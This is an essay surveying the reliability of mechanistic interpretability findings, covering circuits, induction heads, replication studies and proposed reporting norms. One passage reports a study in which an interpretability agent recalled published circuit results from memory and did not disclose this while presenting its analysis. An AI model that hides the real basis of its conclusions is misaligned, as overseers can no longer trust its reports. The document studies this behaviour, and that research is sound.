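In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many explanations for the same small network. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two ways to compute XOR are "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network is small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates. The team also looked for parts of the network that behave like the steps of two candidate algorithms,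 and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. Networks allowed fewer as they learned more functions at once, up to about four, so a language model with thousands of uses for its components might be more constrained than these small networks. But the problem also occurs in language models. Yavuz asked three small models questions such as what the capital of the Eiffel Tower's country is, then patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about which country the tower is in. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("France") above the right one ("Paris"). In 17 of those 28, either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons could cause the switch alone. This was less common when the model had initially given the right answer high confidence, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some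 of the results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many of the field's unreliable findings result from non-identifiability, which means that several explanations fit equally well. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and, with a standard analysis, found brain regions that seemed to respond. Interpretability methods can also find things that aren't there, as when a probe on a BERT with random weights predicted better than chance whether film reviews were positive. Better statistics can prevent some of these errors, but they can't show which of several equally good explanations is right. The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation for probes and using more targeted interventions for circuits, where redundant pathways can each produce the behaviour.

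One objection is that scientists often have several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this, but argues that many incompatible circuits remain even when researchers keep only those that are both faithful and small.

An explanation need not be unique to help people predict and control a model, as long as the alternatives make the same predictions. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe the world differently, without choosing between them because their predictions are identical. But two circuits that match on every tested prompt may still give different outputs on the next one, so even someone who cares only about prediction has to find out where they differ.

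## Findings that held up in larger studies

The name circuit that researchers find depends on the prompts, the ablation method and the search settings. But the explanation of how it works has held up in several models besides GPT-2 Small, and a few other interpretability findings have held up as well or better. These findings need the same scrutiny as the failures, because the failures alone aren't enough to estimate how often findings fail.

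### The name task in larger models

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks included the name task and completing a sentence with a later year. Pythia's developers had saved 154 checkpoints of each model over 300 billion tokens of text.

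Performance on the tasks stayed fairly stable even as individual attention heads gained and lost functions during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as days of the week lost that ability just as another head gained it.

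To find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads, the team measured three links in the chain:

- how much of the answer comes from name movers and from heads that suppress repeated names
- how much these heads depend on S-inhibition heads
- how much the S-inhibition heads depend on heads that detect the repeated name

For each link, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. (The smallest model never learned the task.)

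Some details differed. The 160-million-parameter model did not use duplicate token heads. Heads that suppress repeated names lower the right name's score in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the wrong name's score. The evidence comes from a single model family and 70 prompts of the original type, so it doesn't cover prompts in which both names occur twice, on which the algorithm failed in GPT-2 Small.

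### When a head develops, and where

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott asks what it means for two models to have "the same" mechanism. He lists five respects in which they can match:

- Function: components in both models do the same thing.
- Development: the components appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
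- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to similar regions or structures in the models' weights.

Trott considers only the first strictly necessary, but thinks matches in other respects strengthen the case. He tested for matches in development and position among heads that attend to the previous token, using four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and nine seeds of each. At 16 checkpoints, he gave each model sentences from ten English stories and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

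Trott found that strong previous-token heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve for all seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variance in the strongest head's score. The heads' position was much less consistent; in the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

The regularity in timing is real but coarse. Any two curves that stay low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, and only four of the checkpoints came after step 1,000. Trott also measured only attention, which doesn't show whether the models use these heads in the same way.

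*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models, including one outside the Pythia family. Each had exactly one attention head that was extremely selective for the previous token. This head was in layer 6 in one model, layer 3 in another and layer 5 in the third.

### Induction heads

An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace" and makes it more likely as the next word. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by this copying behaviour in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), but proposed that they also play a major role in in-context learning in general, in large models as well as small ones. In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt, for instance to pick up a task from worked examples.

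The narrower claim that models form induction heads has held up well. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) measured how strongly attention heads attend to the correct earlier token when random text repeats. The best head in each of eight small models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and the length of the training texts predict when induction heads form, regardless of model size.

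Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the wider claim on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues' method identifies as carrying the task. In seven models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap, but heads of one kind tended to score fairly high on the measure for the other kind.

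Ablating induction heads hurt accuracy on tasks with worked examples more than ablating random heads did. But when the ablation spared the top function-vector heads, the damage in models above 1 billion parameters fell to about the level of random ablation. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious damage.

Olsson and colleagues had measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, so the original result at least partly held up. Much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" to mean two different abilities.

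Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, while the reverse never happened. They speculated that induction heads help a model learn the more complex function-vector heads. Researchers would have to change the training to test whether one kind depends on the other.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did so with two models of 1 billion parameters. One trained normally. For the other, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying, about 32% of the total. This second model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower. The team then gave both models five worked examples of tasks such as naming a capital city. The table shows accuracy in percent, first with ordinary prompts and then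 with prompts in which the right answer never appears among the examples:

| Tasks | Ordinary prompts: normal training | Ordinary prompts: copying suppressed | Answer excluded: normal training | Answer excluded: copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Algorithmic (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
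| Whole sentences (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The model with suppressed copying learned the tasks about as well as the normal model, and did better when the answer couldn't be copied from the examples. The normal model's lead on whole-sentence tasks seems to come mostly from copying, since its accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% without copying. Function-vector heads also developed in both models. The main comparison uses one seed per condition, though two 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends. Some induction heads remained, so the experiment doesn't prove that a model could learn the tasks without any.

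Other studies also distinguish between whether a model has induction heads and whether it depends on them. *Reading Without a Reader* ablated the best induction head in each of eight models, and copying clearly got worse in only three. This is weak evidence that copying doesn't depend on induction heads, because other induction heads could have taken over. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) found that ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt in-context learning more than ablating random heads. Yin and Steinhardt had found the same in ablations that did not exclude function-vector heads.

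The claim that transformers develop heads for copying repeated text has held up in larger studies. The broader claim about in-context learning has narrowed to copying and predicting later tokens in a long text.

### What the survivors share

These cases suggest that claims about an algorithm or a type of component hold up better than claims about a particular head, layer or direction. Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on copying circuits also supports this. The connections differed from run to run, but the team could swap internal representations between rare and common words without changing the computation. Labels for individual heads are less reliable. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) rescored the heads of GPT-2 Small and listed the strongest of each type. The list includes all three previous-token heads that Wang and colleagues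 had named, but only two of their four induction heads.

Algorithms do not always hold up better than the components that carry them out. When Nainani and colleagues repeated both names in the prompt, the 26 heads in GPT-2 Small held up better than the algorithm. Choosing a rhyme at the end of the previous line is also an algorithm, but only one of the 14 open models Ma and Rui tested did this.

Researchers can disagree about which algorithm even a small network uses. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two peer-reviewed studies in which Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues reached contradictory conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

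General claims are also more likely to hold up simply because more outcomes count as success. Suppose every head in a model with 144 heads had an independent 1% chance of becoming a previous-token head. A retrained model would then have at least one such head 76% of the time, but would have one in a specified place only 1% of the time. The claim that the model has previous-token heads would usually hold up, even though chance alone determined where they formed.

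A finding is also more likely to hold up when its label is applied loosely. Tigges and colleagues had described one head in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked it on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Induction heads are more convincing because their scores are near 0.9, compared with 0.01 by chance, so the label doesn't depend on a generous cutoff.

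A better explanation for why these findings held up may be that training rewards the components they describe. Trott points out that keeping track of earlier tokens directly helps a model predict the next one. If so, induction heads should become rarer when training rewards copying less or when the model has another way to copy. Şahin and colleagues' experiment supports the first prediction. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) supports the second with 1.7-billion-parameter models that have a dedicated copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better. A change in design can therefore make even a component found in every ordinary transformer much rarer.

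This explanation doesn't cover everything that held up. Function vectors for several tasks still worked when researchers reworded the prompt, and the coarse similarity between vision and language models held in much larger collections, but neither is a component that training obviously rewards.

### No reliable failure rate

Nobody appears to have repeated a random sample of interpretability findings on a larger scale, so there is no good estimate of how often findings fail, and the closest substitutes measure something else.

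*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads interpretability research, runs the code and goes through a checklist. Of the 30 projects it checked, over 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80% had at least one with coherence, such as a conclusion that doesn't match the results.

These figures are not failure rates for published findings. AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects, and people wrote the other ten. The checklist also covers minor faults such as repeated code, and a project failed an item if it failed it in any of three runs. One human-written project lacked the code for two reported experiments, and another had a notebook file that would not open. Such faults make a result harder to check, but they don't show that it is wrong.

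The test of generalization was more lenient. A finding passed if it worked on a new model in at least one example, and the system could try up to three alternatives. This test can detect code that works on only one architecture, but it would miss most of the ways findings weaken or narrow.

The results of automated replication also depend heavily on which AI agent does it. In *RECLAIM* (2026), three agents tried to reproduce claims from the same 100 machine-learning papers and succeeded on 27, 13 and 10 of them. *Mechanist* (2026) had three AI systems reproduce 16 recent interpretability papers, but graded the systems on how reliably they did the work, for example whether they used a smaller dataset without disclosing it. Neither set of scores can be used as a failure rate for findings.

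Even a careful replication can be hard to classify as a success or a failure. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reproduced Anthropic's main results on sparse autoencoders, using open ones for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but still concluded that users should be very cautious.

### Agreement with a published result

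Developers often test automated interpreters by checking whether they reproduce published explanations. In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues warned that this is a poor test. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments on the heads and neuron blocks of known circuits and described what each one does. On six published circuit analyses, it seemed competitive with human experts.

However, Claude could list the heads of the name circuit and their functions from memory. It did not mention this during the analysis, and its explanations mostly avoided the original paper's terms, so its prior knowledge was easy to miss. For another task, it could guess much of the published algorithm.

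To see whether the agent used its evidence, the team mixed the experimental results with shuffled ones. The agent's accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply. Memory therefore can't fully explain its accuracy, but agreement with the published account still doesn't show that the agent worked out the answer. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the agent is wrong, either. Its doubts about the supposed previous-token head led the team to check that head.

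Haklay and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on published explanations of the heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The team used the size of the change as a distance between heads, then scored groups of heads from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads are closer to their own group than to the others. On five tasks, the groups from the original papers scored 0.02 to 0.21, and random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18. The published groupings therefore match what the heads do at least partly, though the score on one task was barely above zero.

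### Selection on both sides

A count of published follow-ups would be misleading even if every follow-up were correct. Reversals are easier to publish than confirmations, so the count can overstate how often findings fail. The same preference for striking results also inflates first reports.

Suppose researchers retest 1,000 findings in larger studies and 200 fail, a true failure rate of 20%. If they publish 30% of the failures and 5% of the confirmations, readers will see 60 failures and 40 confirmations, an apparent failure rate of 60%. Selective publication can also make the rate look too low, because a team that extends its own method has little reason to publicize poor results. If researchers publish 5% of the failures and 30% of the confirmations, readers will see 10 failures and 240 confirmations, an apparent failure rate of 4%.

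Researchers also choose which findings to retest, so neither the successes nor the reversals are a random sample. Sceptics are drawn to results that look fragile, while a study of what generalizes may start with an easy case. Trott chose previous-token heads because he expected even small models to have them, and Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do.

Many confirmations are never published as separate papers. Tigges and colleagues confirmed the timing of induction heads while pursuing other results, and Nainani and colleagues reran the original name prompts only as a baseline for new ones. Lan and colleagues note that replications and negative results also appear in forum posts, social media threads and private messages, where they are hard to find and may later disappear.

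## Reporting norms that follow from the cases

Better reporting can help readers see how far a finding extends, though it can't undo selective publication. The cases suggest eight norms. Other researchers have published some of them, and those marked "new" are inferences from the cases. Few studies need all eight, because a claim about one model on one set of prompts requires less evidence than a claim about language models in general.

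| Norm | Claims that need it | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the scope in the headline sentence | All | A longer sentence | Published in part |
| Check that an intervention works before analysing its geometry | Claims about what a vector encodes | One accuracy test per task | Published |
| Report every task and model beside the pooled figure | Any claim based on an average or correlation across them | A table | Published for tasks, new for models |
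| Treat tasks and models, not pairs, as the units of analysis | Claims about untested tasks or models | More tasks and models, wider error bars | New |
| Explain the choice of prompts and test on others | Claims about a task, not just a set of prompts | Writing new prompts | Testing published, explanation new |
| Include random and simple baselines | Claims that a method is useful or a component special | Time to build a strong baseline | Published |
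| Vary sample size and analysis settings | Claims about the make-up of a circuit or the size of a similarity score | Many reruns | Published for settings, new for sample size |
| Publish null results | General claims and claims about how often something works | Time, for little credit | Published |

### How the cases lead to the norms

People mostly repeat a paper's headline sentence, so it should name the models and tasks. The headline sentence of the post about antonym heads omitted the word list and the mixed ablation result. Joshi and colleagues offer a checklist for matching a claim's wording to its evidence. In one of their examples, a researcher alters activations and the model refuses more requests. They would accept the claim that this intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not "this is the refusal mechanism" or a claim that it also works against new jailbreaks.

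Researchers should test whether an intervention works before studying its geometry. Nadaf's vectors for capitals and sentiment failed, and they produced a misleading correlation. The failures also blocked a planned patching experiment, which was meant to measure how much of a successful run each patch restored, because two of the three tasks had no successful runs. Nadaf used an accuracy cutoff of 0.50 and later 0.10. Neither is obviously right, so a paper should also list the tasks that fail its cutoff. Researchers should also check that the model can do the task without any intervention. In the data that Mueller and colleagues assembled for MIB, GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the name prompts right but none of the additions, so a circuit has no successful addition to explain.

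DoLa helped Llama 1 and hurt Qwen 2, so a report that pools results across models should also give each model's result. Even one task's average can hide failures on individual inputs. In Nadaf's larger study, steering lowered a task's average accuracy in at most 1% of cases. That is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding that steering vectors push the model's answers the wrong way on many individual questions. A report on steering should therefore also give the share of inputs on which steering pushed the answer the wrong way.

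Nadaf's 2,688 pairs provided about as much information as six independent observations, so tasks and models should be the units of analysis. Sellam and colleagues treated training runs as units of analysis when they resampled runs of BERT along with test questions. The same approach would give wider but more accurate error bars for steering vectors.

Authors should explain how they chose their prompts and say how many other sets they tried, because the month vectors failed on prompts that the model handled well. They should then vary the phrasing of the prompts as well as the particular words filled into them. MIB's hidden test set for the name task contains names and objects that the public data lack, but new names alone would not have revealed what happens when both names occur twice.

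Sparse autoencoders lost much of their apparent advantage when researchers improved the baselines. Some controls take very little computing time. Nadaf's shuffled-answer controls kept him from concluding that object colours were readable in all six models. Training those controls and the 1,272 networks they were used to check took about 50 minutes in total on an H200, a data-centre chip.

Sample size belongs among the settings to vary, because the similarity score for vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. For circuits, the size cutoff is a natural first setting to vary. Mueller and colleagues score each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and combine the scores, so no single cutoff determines which method looks best.

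A null result is most useful when it is reported with the smallest effect the test could have detected. Jacopin reported that his patching test could have detected a rhyme-switching rate as low as 1.4%, so readers can distinguish his null result from a failure to look closely enough.

### Disclosing assumptions

In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for an experiment to support a causal claim. For example, if a researcher ablates an attention head and concludes that it helps determine the answer, they are assuming that the ablation did not simply disrupt the model with unfamiliar activations.

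Their protocol has five requirements:

- Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
- If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
- List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
- For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a finding that would count against it.
- Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

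Lin and Liu apply this protocol to the name circuit in GPT-2 Small. One assumption would be that patching does not activate parallel circuits. Their claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with this concern is too harsh, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads that take over after an ablation. Following the protocol would have put that discovery next to the assumption it threatens.

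Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found none with a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight relied fully or partly on a measure such as faithfulness where they should have stated assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is. Lin and Liu also report finding no dedicated sections in a second audit of 30 papers. But the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section, so only the first audit supports that finding.

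The protocol takes little more than writing time unless authors choose to run new tests. It would help most with claims like the early ones about SAEs, which assumed that each model has one correct dictionary. Lin and Liu cite a later study in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. But disclosure can't replace wider testing. DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge emerges in the later layers was public, but only tests on more models showed where the method fails.

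### Reviews that stay open

Disclosure improves a paper before publication, but Lan and colleagues want review to continue afterwards. They propose a shared platform where researchers could attach replications, criticisms and negative results to existing claims at any time. Recurring points would become guidelines, which users could revise as evidence accumulates. The platform would also record which claims depend on which experiments, so it could warn people following a claim if an experiment behind it turned out to be wrong.

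They illustrate an audit with an invented medical model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients. Activation patching seems to show which components produce the decision, and the auditors can reproduce the plots. But the original team measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores of "urgent" and "not urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have almost no effect, or a negative one. The auditors reject the causal claim until the team repeats the study with better measures.

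Such a platform would help keep replications from being lost in private messages, but it would not ensure that anyone runs them. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work earns little prestige, and suggest rewarding it with public portfolios of reviews and replications. The platform does not yet have the active users it needs.

### Shared tests and advance plans

MIB standardizes some choices that teams would otherwise make themselves by supplying four tasks, fixed pairs of prompts for patching, common scores and public leaderboards. Teams can develop their methods on public data, but a hidden test set determines the official score. This makes comparisons between methods fairer. A good score doesn't establish that a particular finding is correct, because a search method can do well on average and still produce a misleading circuit for a new task. Mueller and colleagues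 say that any set of models or tasks will be incomplete, and warn that repeated work on the same tasks can lead researchers to optimize for a narrow range of prompts.

Researchers who preregister a study design it themselves and record the plan before they see the results. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* (2023) proposes a short template for machine learning, meant to reduce decisions that depend on the data and accidental reuse of test data. Registered reports go further, as Gundersen (2021) explains in *The Case Against Registered Reports*. Before the results are known, reviewers judge the plan and the journal provisionally commits to publishing the study. This commitment directly addresses the problem of missing null results.

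Two of the cases show how preregistration works in interpretability. Nadaf recorded an expected accuracy for every task, so readers can see how far he underestimated the vectors on past tenses, where he predicted 0.35 to 0.55 and got 0.82 to 0.98. Mahale fixed the thresholds in advance and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome. Circuit size turned out to distort the planned pooled comparisons, but Mahale published them as promised, with the breakdown by size beside them. That is a sensible way to handle a flawed plan, since dropping the planned analysis would have made the preregistration pointless.

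Preregistration suits a confirmatory claim, such as "this vector will also work on verbs", but is of little use to someone still looking for a hypothesis. Other proposals set standards for the claims themselves. For instance, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee et al., 2026) argues that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

### A rule for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a numerical test for explanations that a company submits to a regulator. The company lists every analysis setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, and publishes a fixed program that turns a circuit into a claim. It then runs all the combinations. It may file the claim only if

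share of analyses that lead to the most common claim ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 0.2, at least eight out of ten analyses must agree. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, the most common claim reached 41.1% agreement, below the 80%, 90% and 95% thresholds that Mahale considered. Even the vaguest kind of statement, with only two possible versions, reached 72.9%.

The rule is practical because the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is right. But a company could influence the result by defining a narrow range of settings, or by making a claim so vague that every circuit supports it. A regulator would therefore have to review the list of settings and require a minimum level of detail. Analyses that find no circuit are another difficulty. Mahale leaves them out, but if they counted as disagreement, the 41.1% would fall to about 20%.

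Passing the test would show that a claim is stable, though all the analyses could still share the same mistake. Mahale describes the measurement as taking little compute relative to the sweep of circuit searches. That is true for someone who has already run the sweep, which here took 1,320 searches on a small model, but a company with a single circuit would have to run the remaining searches. This extra work is easier to justify for a legal filing than for an ordinary research paper.

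### A worked report

Suppose a team builds a steering vector from 40 geography questions by subtracting the average activation for confident answers from the average for hesitant ones. Without the vector, an open model says that it is unsure in 4 of its 40 answers. With the vector, it does so in 28. The team writes:

> We have found the direction that language models use to express uncertainty.

"The direction" implies that there is only one, and "language models" generalizes from a single model. "Use" implies that the model relies on this direction even when nobody is steering it. "Uncertainty" implies that the model hedges because it is uncertain, but the direction may only change its wording.

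The team then runs a larger study. It draws 200 random questions of each of six kinds from public collections and asks them in three wordings written in advance. It chooses the layer and strength on separate questions. As baselines, it uses a random vector of the same length and a written instruction to admit doubt. Finally, it repeats the whole procedure in a second model. The table shows the percentage of answers that express doubt in model A, and the gain from the vector in model B:

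| Questions | A: no vector | A: random vector | A: instruction | A: steering vector | B: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 10 | 12 | 58 | 70 | +41 |
| History | 14 | 13 | 55 | 61 | +35 |
| Science | 12 | 15 | 60 | 52 | +28 |
| Medicine | 31 | 30 | 66 | 68 | +22 |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 5 | 35 | 6 | +1 |
| Code | 6 | 8 | 41 | 3 | −2 |
| Average | 13 | 14 | 53 | 43 | +21 |

The average gain in model A is about 30 points, but no kind of question shows a gain close to that. The changes on arithmetic and code are small enough to be due to chance. The vector also makes both models hedge about as often on right answers as on wrong ones, so it doesn't make them better at recognising their mistakes. With other layers and strengths, the average gain in model A ranges from 17 to 30 points.

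It would be tempting to write that the vector works on "factual questions". But the team noticed that grouping only after seeing the results, so it would need to test the idea on new subjects. Two models are also far too few for a claim about models in general, because up to 78% of models could be exceptions. Readers could rely on this sentence:

> In models A and B, the vector made answers about geography, history, science and medicine express doubt 22 to 60 percentage points more often, whether or not the answers were right. It had no detectable effect on arithmetic or code.

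In the next sentence, researchers should report that in model A a written instruction did about as well as the vector on the first four subjects and much better on the other two. Someone who only wants a more cautious chatbot would then know to try the instruction first. The vector may still interest researchers studying how the model produces hesitant language.

### Objections to larger studies

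Researchers can often get a better answer from the same amount of computing by testing more tasks with fewer prompts each. Suppose a vector's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a team can run 2,400 prompts, half of them with the vector. If it uses them on three tasks, the standard error of the average effect is about 9 points. If it spreads them over 24 tasks, the standard error is less than 4 points, even though the result for each task is noisier. The main drawback is the time it takes to write the extra tasks.

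This doesn't help when even one run takes a lot of compute. Lan and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing requires too much compute on the largest models. Researchers can then narrow the claim. A team that can test only one model on one task can still name both in its headline sentence.

Another worry is that standards will discourage exploration. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. The requirements should also depend on the stage of research. A researcher still looking for ideas shouldn't have to test 12 tasks before posting an odd result, but can say how many things they tried. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, disclosed that only about a quarter of their prompts gave satisfying insight, so readers can treat the published examples as leads without mistaking them for typical cases.

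Existence claims, such as the one about rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, don't need to be tested on more tasks or models. But a deep study of a single model still needs baselines and varied analysis settings to test whether the effect is real. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing one head seemed to show that it drove a repetition feature, but the effect disappeared under mean ablation. A conclusion based on zeroing alone would have been wrong even about that one head in that one model.

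A more fundamental objection is that explanations matter less than results. If a method works on a well-chosen task, it may not matter whether its user has found the single correct circuit. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues describe how their team at Google DeepMind moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a larger safety goal. In a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda pointed to Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model notices that it is being tested, where simple steering did better than complex methods.

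This approach already includes one of the eight norms, because Nanda and colleagues want researchers to design new methods only after simple baselines have failed. It also makes some of the other norms less important. For example, a team that only wants to block harmful requests has little reason to measure how its circuit changes under seven kinds of ablation.

But success on a proxy task may not extend to other tasks. One lie detector scored above 0.96 on its developers' tests but 0.374 on other questions in another model. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also work on the proxy but fail on the real goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post that largely endorses the new approach, warns that as people optimize for a proxy, it tends to track the real goal less well. Anyone who judges a method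 by its usefulness therefore still has to name the tasks on which it was useful, and test it on others before relying on it there.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is almost impossible to foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its applications. This is a good reason not to demand usefulness from every study, but studies should still follow the norms on scope and baselines, because even a discovery with no foreseeable use has to be true of the models it describes.
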